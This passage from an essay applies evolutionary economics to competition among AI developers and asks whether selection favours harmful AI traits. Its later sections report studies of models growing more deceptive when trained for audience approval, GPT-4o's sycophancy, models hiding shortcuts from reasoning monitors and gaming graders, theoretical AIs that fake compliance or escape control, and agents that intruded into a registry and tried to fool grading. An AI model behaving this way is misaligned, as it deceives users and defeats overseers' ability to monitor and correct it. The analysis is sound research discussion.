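Counting bankruptcies is a poor way to test whether competition erodes safety, because if careful AI companies copy careless ones, every company may survive while the careful routines disappear.

Although this model is evolutionary, Nelson was wary of starting from biology. In a 2007 exchange that Levallois describes, Nelson advised economists to study the processes at work in an industry and build their theory around them. Hodgson and Knudsen preferred to start from a general theory and derive hypotheses to test. Looking back on the 1982 book, Winter wrote that evolutionary economics requires much closer attention to how businesses are organized and pursue profit than mainstream economics does. Following that advice, someone predicting how AI companies will behave would first study how they raise money, copy each other and lose customers.

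### Do firms change, or do new firms replace them?

The sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman gave learning within firms a much smaller role than Nelson and Winter did. In their theory, organizational ecology, firms are hard to change and keep the main features they started with. Industries change mostly because new firms open and old ones close, so, on this view, researchers should count openings and closures instead of studying managers' plans. *Untangling the Conceptual Issues Raised in Reydon and Scholz’s Critique* (Dollimore 2013) explains that Hannan and Freeman meant this as a correction to theories that exaggerated how flexible firms are.

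If they are right, a laboratory founded to develop AI cautiously should stay cautious, and the industry should become careless only as careless newcomers replace cautious laboratories. OpenAI's move away from a purely non-profit structure doesn't fit this pattern well.

Hannan and Freeman considered their theory Darwinian, but Reydon and Scholz deny that it is. Dollimore accepts part of their criticism because the theory doesn't explain how knowledge that helps firms survive passes from one firm to another. She considers the theory incomplete and suggests treating firms as interactors and adding a replicator that carries their knowledge.

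Reydon and Scholz (2014), in *Darwinism and Organizational Ecology*, reply that this doesn't solve the problem, because firms don't "breed true" or even breed at all. A fast deer tends to have fast fawns, but a profitable bank doesn't produce similar banks, and its routines may spread just as easily to other kinds of firms.

Routines can spread between unrelated AI companies because employees change jobs, researchers publish their methods, and developers study each other's products. This makes it hard for any company to remain much more careful or careless than the rest.

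### How fast market shares change

Economists often describe competition between firms with a replicator equation, in which firms that are more efficient than average gain market share. A simple version is

$$\Delta s_i = a\,s_i\,\frac{E_i-\bar{E}}{\bar{E}}$$

Here $s_i$ is a firm's market share, $E_i$ its efficiency and $\bar{E}$ the market's average efficiency, weighted by market share. The selection coefficient $a$ measures how strongly customers respond to differences in efficiency. If $a$ is 1, market shares change just as the shares of types do in the Price equation, with efficiency in place of fitness.

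If the coefficient is 1, a firm that has 20% of the market and is 10% more efficient than average will see its share rise to 22% in a year. If the coefficient is 0.1, its share will rise to only 20.2%. Assuming that its rivals are all as efficient as one another and that no firm improves, it would take about 12 years to reach half the market in the first case and about 113 in the second.

The same equation can show how much a developer loses by being careful. Suppose a careful AI company and a careless one each have half the market, and safety work makes the careful one either 2% or 20% less efficient than its rival.

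| Efficiency lost to safety work | Careful company's share after ten years if $a$ = 1 | If $a$ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 45% | 49.5% |
| 20% | 10% | 44.5% |

The careful company comes close to disappearing only if safety work is expensive and customers are very responsive. But AI markets may move faster than this. If customers switched products so readily that each step took a quarter rather than a year, the ten steps would take two and a half years.

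### What the data show

In *Productivity, market selection and corporate growth*, Dosi, Moschella and colleagues (2015) estimated the strength of selection from the records of 36,144 manufacturing firms in France, Germany, the UK and the US, mostly for 2000 to 2007. They divided each industry's productivity growth into the part that came from firms becoming more productive and the part that came from employment shifting towards firms that were already more productive.

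Suppose two firms each employ half of an industry's workers and produce 100 and 120 units per worker. A year later they produce 105 and 124, and the more productive firm's share of the workers has risen to 52%. Average productivity rises from 110 to 114.88. Improvements inside the firms account for 4.49 of the 4.88 increase, and the shift of workers accounts for 0.39, or about 8%.

The real figures were similar. In the median industry, the shift towards more productive firms contributed 10% of productivity growth in France, 9% in the US, 6% in the UK and −1% in Germany, where employment moved slightly towards less productive firms. In computers and electronics, perhaps the closest of these industries to AI, the shift contributed 51% in the UK, around 30% in France and the US, and −3% in Germany. The strength of selection can therefore vary widely between countries, even within one industry.

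Dosi and colleagues consider this an indirect measure of selection, so they also tested how well a firm's productivity predicted its sales growth. It explained 19% of the variation in growth in France, 18% in Germany, 15% in the US and 14% in the UK. Nearly all of this came from firms growing after their productivity had recently improved, and staying more productive than rivals gave a firm hardly any advantage. Productivity also varied widely enough for markets to select on it. In the UK, a firm one standard deviation above its industry's average was more than three times as productive as a firm one standard deviation below.

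*Corporate performances and market selection. Some comparative evidence*, an earlier study by Bottazzi, Dosi and colleagues, found an even weaker connection between productivity and growth among Italian and French manufacturers. Dosi and colleagues estimated that productivity explained 3% to 5% of the variation in growth there, and averaging the figures over four or five years didn't strengthen the connection. More efficient firms did make higher profits, but in most industries profits explained only about 5% of the variation in growth. Friedman's argument depends on profitable firms expanding, and these firms often didn't.

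These results may arise partly because most studies measure output in money. Suppose two concrete makers have the same number of workers. One makes 110 tons and sells them at $90 a ton, for $9,900, while the other makes 100 tons and sells them at $100 a ton, for $10,000. The second looks more productive because it charges more. *Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency* (Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson, 2008) avoided this problem by studying industries with separate data on prices and quantities.

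Foster and colleagues found that firms that produced more with the same resources tended to charge less. Earlier studies had measured output in money, so they mixed up the effects of efficiency and demand and underestimated how much each affects survival. Markets select firms for profitability, which depends on both efficiency and what customers will pay. Dosi and Bottazzi's groups also measured output in money, so they may have underestimated the effect of efficiency.

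Dosi and colleagues also couldn't tell whether a firm that disappeared from their data had closed, so their results mostly concern firms that survived. Selection may be much harsher on new firms, about half of which close within five years. None of these researchers measured safety or studied AI companies.

Aldrich and colleagues treat it as an empirical question whether populations change more through selection or through changes in their members. Among established manufacturers, changes inside firms clearly matter more. If AI companies are similar, a developer is unlikely to go out of business because it spends a few percent of its revenue on testing, but we also can't rely on the market to eliminate careless developers. Most changes in safety would come from decisions inside companies, including decisions to copy competitors.

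### Selection among AI developers

AI developers depend on investors as well as customers, so the exception Friedman mentioned is normal for them. In 2024, OpenAI expected to lose about $5 billion on revenue of about $3.7 billion, but it could keep expanding because investors covered the difference. Patient investors weaken selection against costly safety work, because they let a company spend heavily on testing while it loses money.

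Impatient investors have the opposite effect. They can see a model's benchmark scores and sales more easily than the accidents its developer prevented, and they act on their expectations without waiting for profits. If most of them moved their money to whichever developer seemed ahead, a short delay for testing could cost a developer far more than the tests themselves. The weak connection between profit and growth in manufacturing is therefore little evidence of how strong selection through investment might be.

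Because only a handful of companies train the most capable models, chance has a large effect on which ones survive. If one of five developers failed for reasons unrelated to safety, there would be a 20% chance that it was the most careful one, and the others might conclude that caution had ruined it. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* describes a model by Jerker Denrell and colleagues in which persistent and occasionally extreme luck leads selection to favor less skilled firms. Early success in AI could similarly go to a company that took a dangerous gamble and was lucky.

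Size can also protect a company from competition. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* describes William Barnett's theory that large organizations survive even if they are weak competitors, because their position protects them. A large technology company with income from other products can afford safety work that would bankrupt a start-up. The same protection would keep the company in business if it were careless, so its managers' goals matter more than they would in a fiercely competitive market.

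Developers also copy each other within months. OpenAI previewed o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, in January 2025. Suppose a new ability earns its developer the same extra income each month until competitors match it. If they will match it in six months regardless of when it is released, delaying the release for two months of safety testing costs a third of that income. If they need two years, the delay costs a twelfth. Fast imitation therefore strengthens the pressure to release quickly when competitors are already working on the same idea. The pressure is weaker if they can start copying only after the release, because a later release then delays the copies too.

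Imitation can also make safety cheaper. Once one developer finds a reliable way to detect a fault, others may be able to adopt it without paying for the original research. They have more reason to do so if customers care about the fault.

Selection for profitability can reward some kinds of safety. A bank that uses an AI agent will pay more for one that doesn't lose its money, so a developer that prevents such losses may grow even if its costs are higher. But the bank has much less reason to pay for protection against harm to strangers, such as criminals using the same model to attack a hospital. Selection against safety measures that raise costs should therefore be strongest where the people at risk aren't the customers.

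Regulators can change this by making developers pay for harm to outsiders, or by requiring all of them to run the same tests. Alchian pointed out that a firm's success depends on how it compares with its actual competitors. If one company voluntarily runs a test that costs 2% of its revenue, careless competitors gain an advantage, but they don't if the test costs every developer 2%. The rule has to cover everyone who competes for the same customers, or developers in countries without it will gain the advantage.

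Governments also buy from and fund AI developers. They might buy only from developers that pass strict tests, which would make careful work more profitable. But a government that wants its own AI industry for military reasons could keep a careless developer in business with subsidies and contracts, even if private customers and investors had abandoned it.

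## Does competition favour harmful traits in AI systems?

Even fierce competition would do little damage if it rewarded the traits people want, but Hendrycks predicts that it will reward selfishness. Selfishness has several meanings, and evidence for it in one sense is easy to mistake for evidence for it in another.

### Selfish genes, selfish behavior and selfish motives

Dawkins calls genes selfish only as a figure of speech, while Hendrycks calls AIs selfish because of how they behave. In everyday speech, calling someone selfish is a claim about their motives, namely that they care mostly about themselves.

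Dawkins stressed that a selfish gene can produce an altruistic animal, such as a worker bee that dies for the hive. Genes for docility in dogs are selfish in the same sense, since they spread when people breed from dogs that don't bite. We therefore can't infer from an AI design's spread how it treats people.

Selfish behavior doesn't require a selfish motive. The parasitic programs in Tierra used their neighbors' copying code without wanting anything. Hendrycks accepts this in his definition of selfishness, but he writes in his introduction that selfish AIs will have "no motivation to cooperate with humans". That doesn't follow from their behavior. A chatbot may flatter people only because flattery earned high ratings in training, and it may have no aim that would make it resist retraining.

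We also cannot infer behavior from motives. An AI that cared only about its own survival might serve people faithfully as long as they could switch it off. Changing what people reward may be enough to stop harmful behavior that has no motive behind it, but an AI that wants to survive could adapt to the new rewards and still have that motive.

### Training models to win an audience

The most direct evidence on what competition rewards concerns behavior. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained language models to compete for customers, votes and attention, and measured whether the models became less honest. The title refers to Alexander's essay on competitors who sacrifice something they all value.

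El and Zou had two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches for Amazon products, campaign statements for political candidates, and social media posts about news articles, with instructions to stay truthful. Each model wrote two versions of a message. GPT-4o-mini simulated an audience of 20 people, who commented on both versions and picked one. El and Zou then trained each model on the version that most of the audience preferred. In a second method, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments.

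Each trained model then competed against its untrained self on new products, candidates or articles, 1,024 for each task. GPT-4o checked the messages for faults. These are the results for the second method:

| Task and model | Share of contests won by trained model | False or misleading messages before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
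| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

The paper's abstract pairs 6.3% more sales with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, a 4.9% gain in votes with 22.3% more disinformation, and 7.5% more social media engagement with 188.6% more disinformation. Only the social media figures come from one model trained in one way. The sales figures come from two training methods, and the election figures from two models. The percentages also describe increases from small counts. Misleading sales pitches rose from about 23 in 1,024 to about 27, and false social media posts rose from about 17 to 49.

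Something other than deception may have won the audience. In sales, Qwen's misleading pitches increased by 40% but it gained almost no customers. On social media, Llama gained users while its disinformation fell by 29%. In one example, a trained model wrote that a watch case was made of soft silicone, although the product description didn't mention silicone. Customers may have liked the detail, and a true detail might have worked as well. To find out, researchers would have to compare equally vivid true and false messages.

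The results also depend on the audience. El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people described by age, education and income instead of short biographies. Misleading sales pitches and populist campaign language still increased, by 18% and 19% on average. But election disinformation didn't change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behavior fell by about 6%.

Real people preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%, close to the 55.9% in the simulation. However, they only had to say which description made them more likely to buy. They couldn't discover that a case wasn't silicone, return it or warn other customers. El and Zou accept that real users might penalize invented claims. The experiment is therefore better evidence about one-off persuasion than about markets where sellers depend on repeat customers.

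### Users who liked being flattered

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, much more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

User approval influenced both the training of the update and the decision to release it. During training, OpenAI added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it thinks weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy. Before the launch, a small group of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users. It began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release.

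The approval ratings changed the model itself. Selection between versions happened only when OpenAI used approval in the trial to help it choose between the new version and the old one.

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, and many users campaigned to get the old model back. OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers within days, then removed it from ChatGPT in February 2026 despite more protests. In 2023, Hendrycks had imagined a charming AI companion whose users would protest against its deletion. Users' attachment to GPT-4o was enough to keep it available for longer, even without any drive in the model to preserve itself.

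The campaign doesn't show that people wanted the most sycophantic version, since OpenAI had already withdrawn it. It's also unclear whether GPT-4o spread at its users' expense. Many of them believed that it helped them, and thumbs-up ratings can't show whether they were right.

### Pressure towards reliability

The withdrawal is also evidence that developers select against harmful traits, even popular ones. OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even if trial users liked the model. When El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o-mini on campaign messages, OpenAI's training service rejected the job. They found no similar restriction on training models to sell products or attract attention.

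Government regulation also affects which AI systems succeed. In the US, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive business practices, so a seller whose AI invents product details could win customers and then face legal action. How well this works depends on whether anyone notices the false claim and whether the penalty exceeds the profit.

Some recent test results are encouraging. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) report that Google's model didn't sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it, although in rare cases it tried to game its grading during training. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers testing by outside organizations and monitoring after release. Boudry and Friederich expect this kind of human control to keep AI docile, but developers can reward good behavior only as far as they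 can tell it from bad.

### Removing a fault or hiding it

Google has described a training accident that nearly hid a fault from developers. The model, like other recent ones, wrote out its reasoning before answering. Google meant to penalize it for taking shortcuts, but accidentally penalized the written reasoning as well. According to Dragan and Popa, openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, while the share taken without mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who counted only the openly discussed shortcuts would have greatly overestimated how well the penalty worked.

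Baker and colleagues similarly found in 2025 that when they penalized bad behavior visible in a model's reasoning, strong enough training led the model to hide the behavior instead of giving it up.

Training one model differs from selection in a population. In Google's accident, a training process adjusted a single model's weights; secretive models did not multiply as honest ones died out. The same is true of *Moloch's Bargain*, where the audience selected messages rather than models. In the Price equation, changes of this kind belong to the transmission term.

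These experiments are still relevant to selection because they show what behaviour a reward can produce. If developers also use the reward to decide which models to keep, selection could favour the same behaviour as training. Harris's model describes this kind of selection and finds that deception rises to its maximum when it is advantageous, but the model assumes that advantage.

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models a population in which concealment uses resources. In its example, self-directed AI systems put all their resources into making copies of themselves. Compliant systems use 10% of their resources to help people, fakers use 15% to look compliant, and escapees use 20% to spread outside human control. People reduce the number of copies a system can make if they judge it self-directed. They misjudge 10% of self-directed systems and 10% of compliant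 ones, and never catch fakers or escapees.

The table gives each type's growth, where 1 is the growth of a self-directed system that nobody penalizes.

| Cut in copies | Self-directed | Compliant | Faking | Escaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 30% | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 90% | 0.19 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.80 |

Compliant systems grow fastest only if the penalty is a cut of about 12% to 56%. A weaker penalty doesn't deter self-direction, and a stronger one does too much harm to compliant systems that people misjudge. If faking compliance took less effort than helping, no penalty could make compliance the best strategy, and developers would have to make tests harder to fool instead.

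### When selection favors helping people

In his 1863 letter, Butler also suggested that machines would treat people kindly because they would depend on us. Lo and Zhao find that dependence isn't enough. Suppose helpful AIs make people richer, and people buy more computers for every kind of AI. The unhelpful AIs get the same benefit without using any resources to help people, so they spread faster. Selection favors helpfulness only if people direct their support to the AIs that help them.

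In the model, copies of an AI share weights and infrastructure, so a fault or a power failure can disable them all at once. People then restore some of the copies. If a family of AIs has been helpful, it loses some growth in normal times but recovers better after a failure. Selection can therefore favor a family in which some copies help and others don't. Without any other rewards, the share of helpful behavior that gives the fastest long-run growth is

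$$f^* = \frac{p}{c} - (1-p)\,\frac{1-s+h}{2s-1}$$

Here $p$ is the chance of a failure in each AI generation, and $c$ is the share of its resources that a copy gives up by helping. People restore a helpful copy with probability $s$, which must be above one half, and an unhelpful copy with probability $1-s$. $h$ is the AIs' ability to restore themselves relative to people's ability to restore them. A result below 0 means selection favours no helpfulness, and a result above 1 means it favours complete helpfulness.

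Suppose that failures occur in 5% of generations and helping costs 10% of a copy's resources.

| People's accuracy ($s$) | AIs' ability to restore themselves ($h$) | Helpful share |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 50% |
| 80% | 0 | 18% |
| 74% | 0 | 0% |
| 100% | 0.25 | 26% |
| 100% | 0.53 | 0% |

Helpfulness disappears if people identify helpful copies correctly less than about three-quarters of the time, or if the AIs' ability to restore themselves reaches a little over half of people's ability to restore them. Rewards in normal times can support more helpfulness. If people identify helpful copies with 90% accuracy and give each copy they choose extra resources worth 12.5% of its normal output, the advantage of helping is 0.8 × 12.5% = 10%. This covers the cost of helping, so selection favours complete helpfulness.

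These conditions may not last. AIs might invest in restoring themselves, or become so numerous that people can't restore enough of them. People may also stop checking which AIs are helpful, because checking takes time and money while everyone shares the benefit. If developers enforce helpfulness and then give up control, helpfulness can disappear quickly. If helpful AIs get no special support and have a 5% disadvantage in each generation, with 50 AI generations per human generation, the ratio of helpful to unhelpful AIs falls to about 8% of its starting value within one human generation.

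Even if selection favours some helpful behaviour in AI systems, their other behaviour may do enough harm to shrink the human population. Lo and Zhao assume that self-directed behaviour harms people, though a self-directed AI could ignore people without harming them. They describe their thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts, because nobody knows the real values. They also define alignment by behaviour, so an AI could meet their conditions whatever its motives.

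### When selection favors keeping rules

In *Alignment by Socialization*, Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026) consider an AI that must choose between finishing a task and obeying a rule. As in Lo and Zhao's comparison of Darwinian and agent-directed evolution, a family of AIs grows fastest in the long run when the share of copies making each choice matches how often that choice succeeds. If people reward finishing the task 80% of the time and obeying the rule 20% of the time, 80% of the copies in the fastest-growing family put the task first.

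Selection therefore produces complete obedience only where people never reward breaking the rule. If they reward it one time in twenty, the fastest-growing family breaks it equally often. This result also depends on all the copies sharing the same fate. If each customer judged a separate copy independently, selection would favour whichever choice was rewarded more often, and in the example every copy would put the task first.

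Giving an AI a second goal isn't a reliable solution. Brennan and colleagues show that if an AI weighs its task against a rule in fixed proportions, a valuable enough task will eventually outweigh the rule, even where people never reward breaking it. An AI that learns from people's rewards can do better, but it can also unlearn the rule. Suppose it decides by counting past cases, and people rewarded the rule in 90 and the task in 10. It will put the task first 10% of the time. If people then reward only the task, this rises to 25% after 20 more cases and 50% after 80 in total. If the AI started with ten times as many past cases, the change would take ten times as long, unless it forgets old ones.

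A built-in ban can't weaken in this way, but experience also can't correct it if it is mistaken. Bans are therefore most useful where a single violation would be disastrous and people are confident that the rule is right.

Brennan and colleagues use the model to interpret the OpenAI agents' intrusion into Hugging Face. About 1,200 agents were working on cybersecurity tasks that rewarded them only for capturing a hidden piece of text. For 30% to 40% of the targets, the intended route to the text was closed. The agents turned a shared software registry into a message board, and about 700 of them took part in the intrusion. Much of their activity was an attempt to understand or fool the grading system. If developers copied only the agents that succeeded at such tasks, selection would favor agents that always put the task first. But the incident doesn't show where the behavior came from, and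 some agents refused to take part or helped others without gaining anything.
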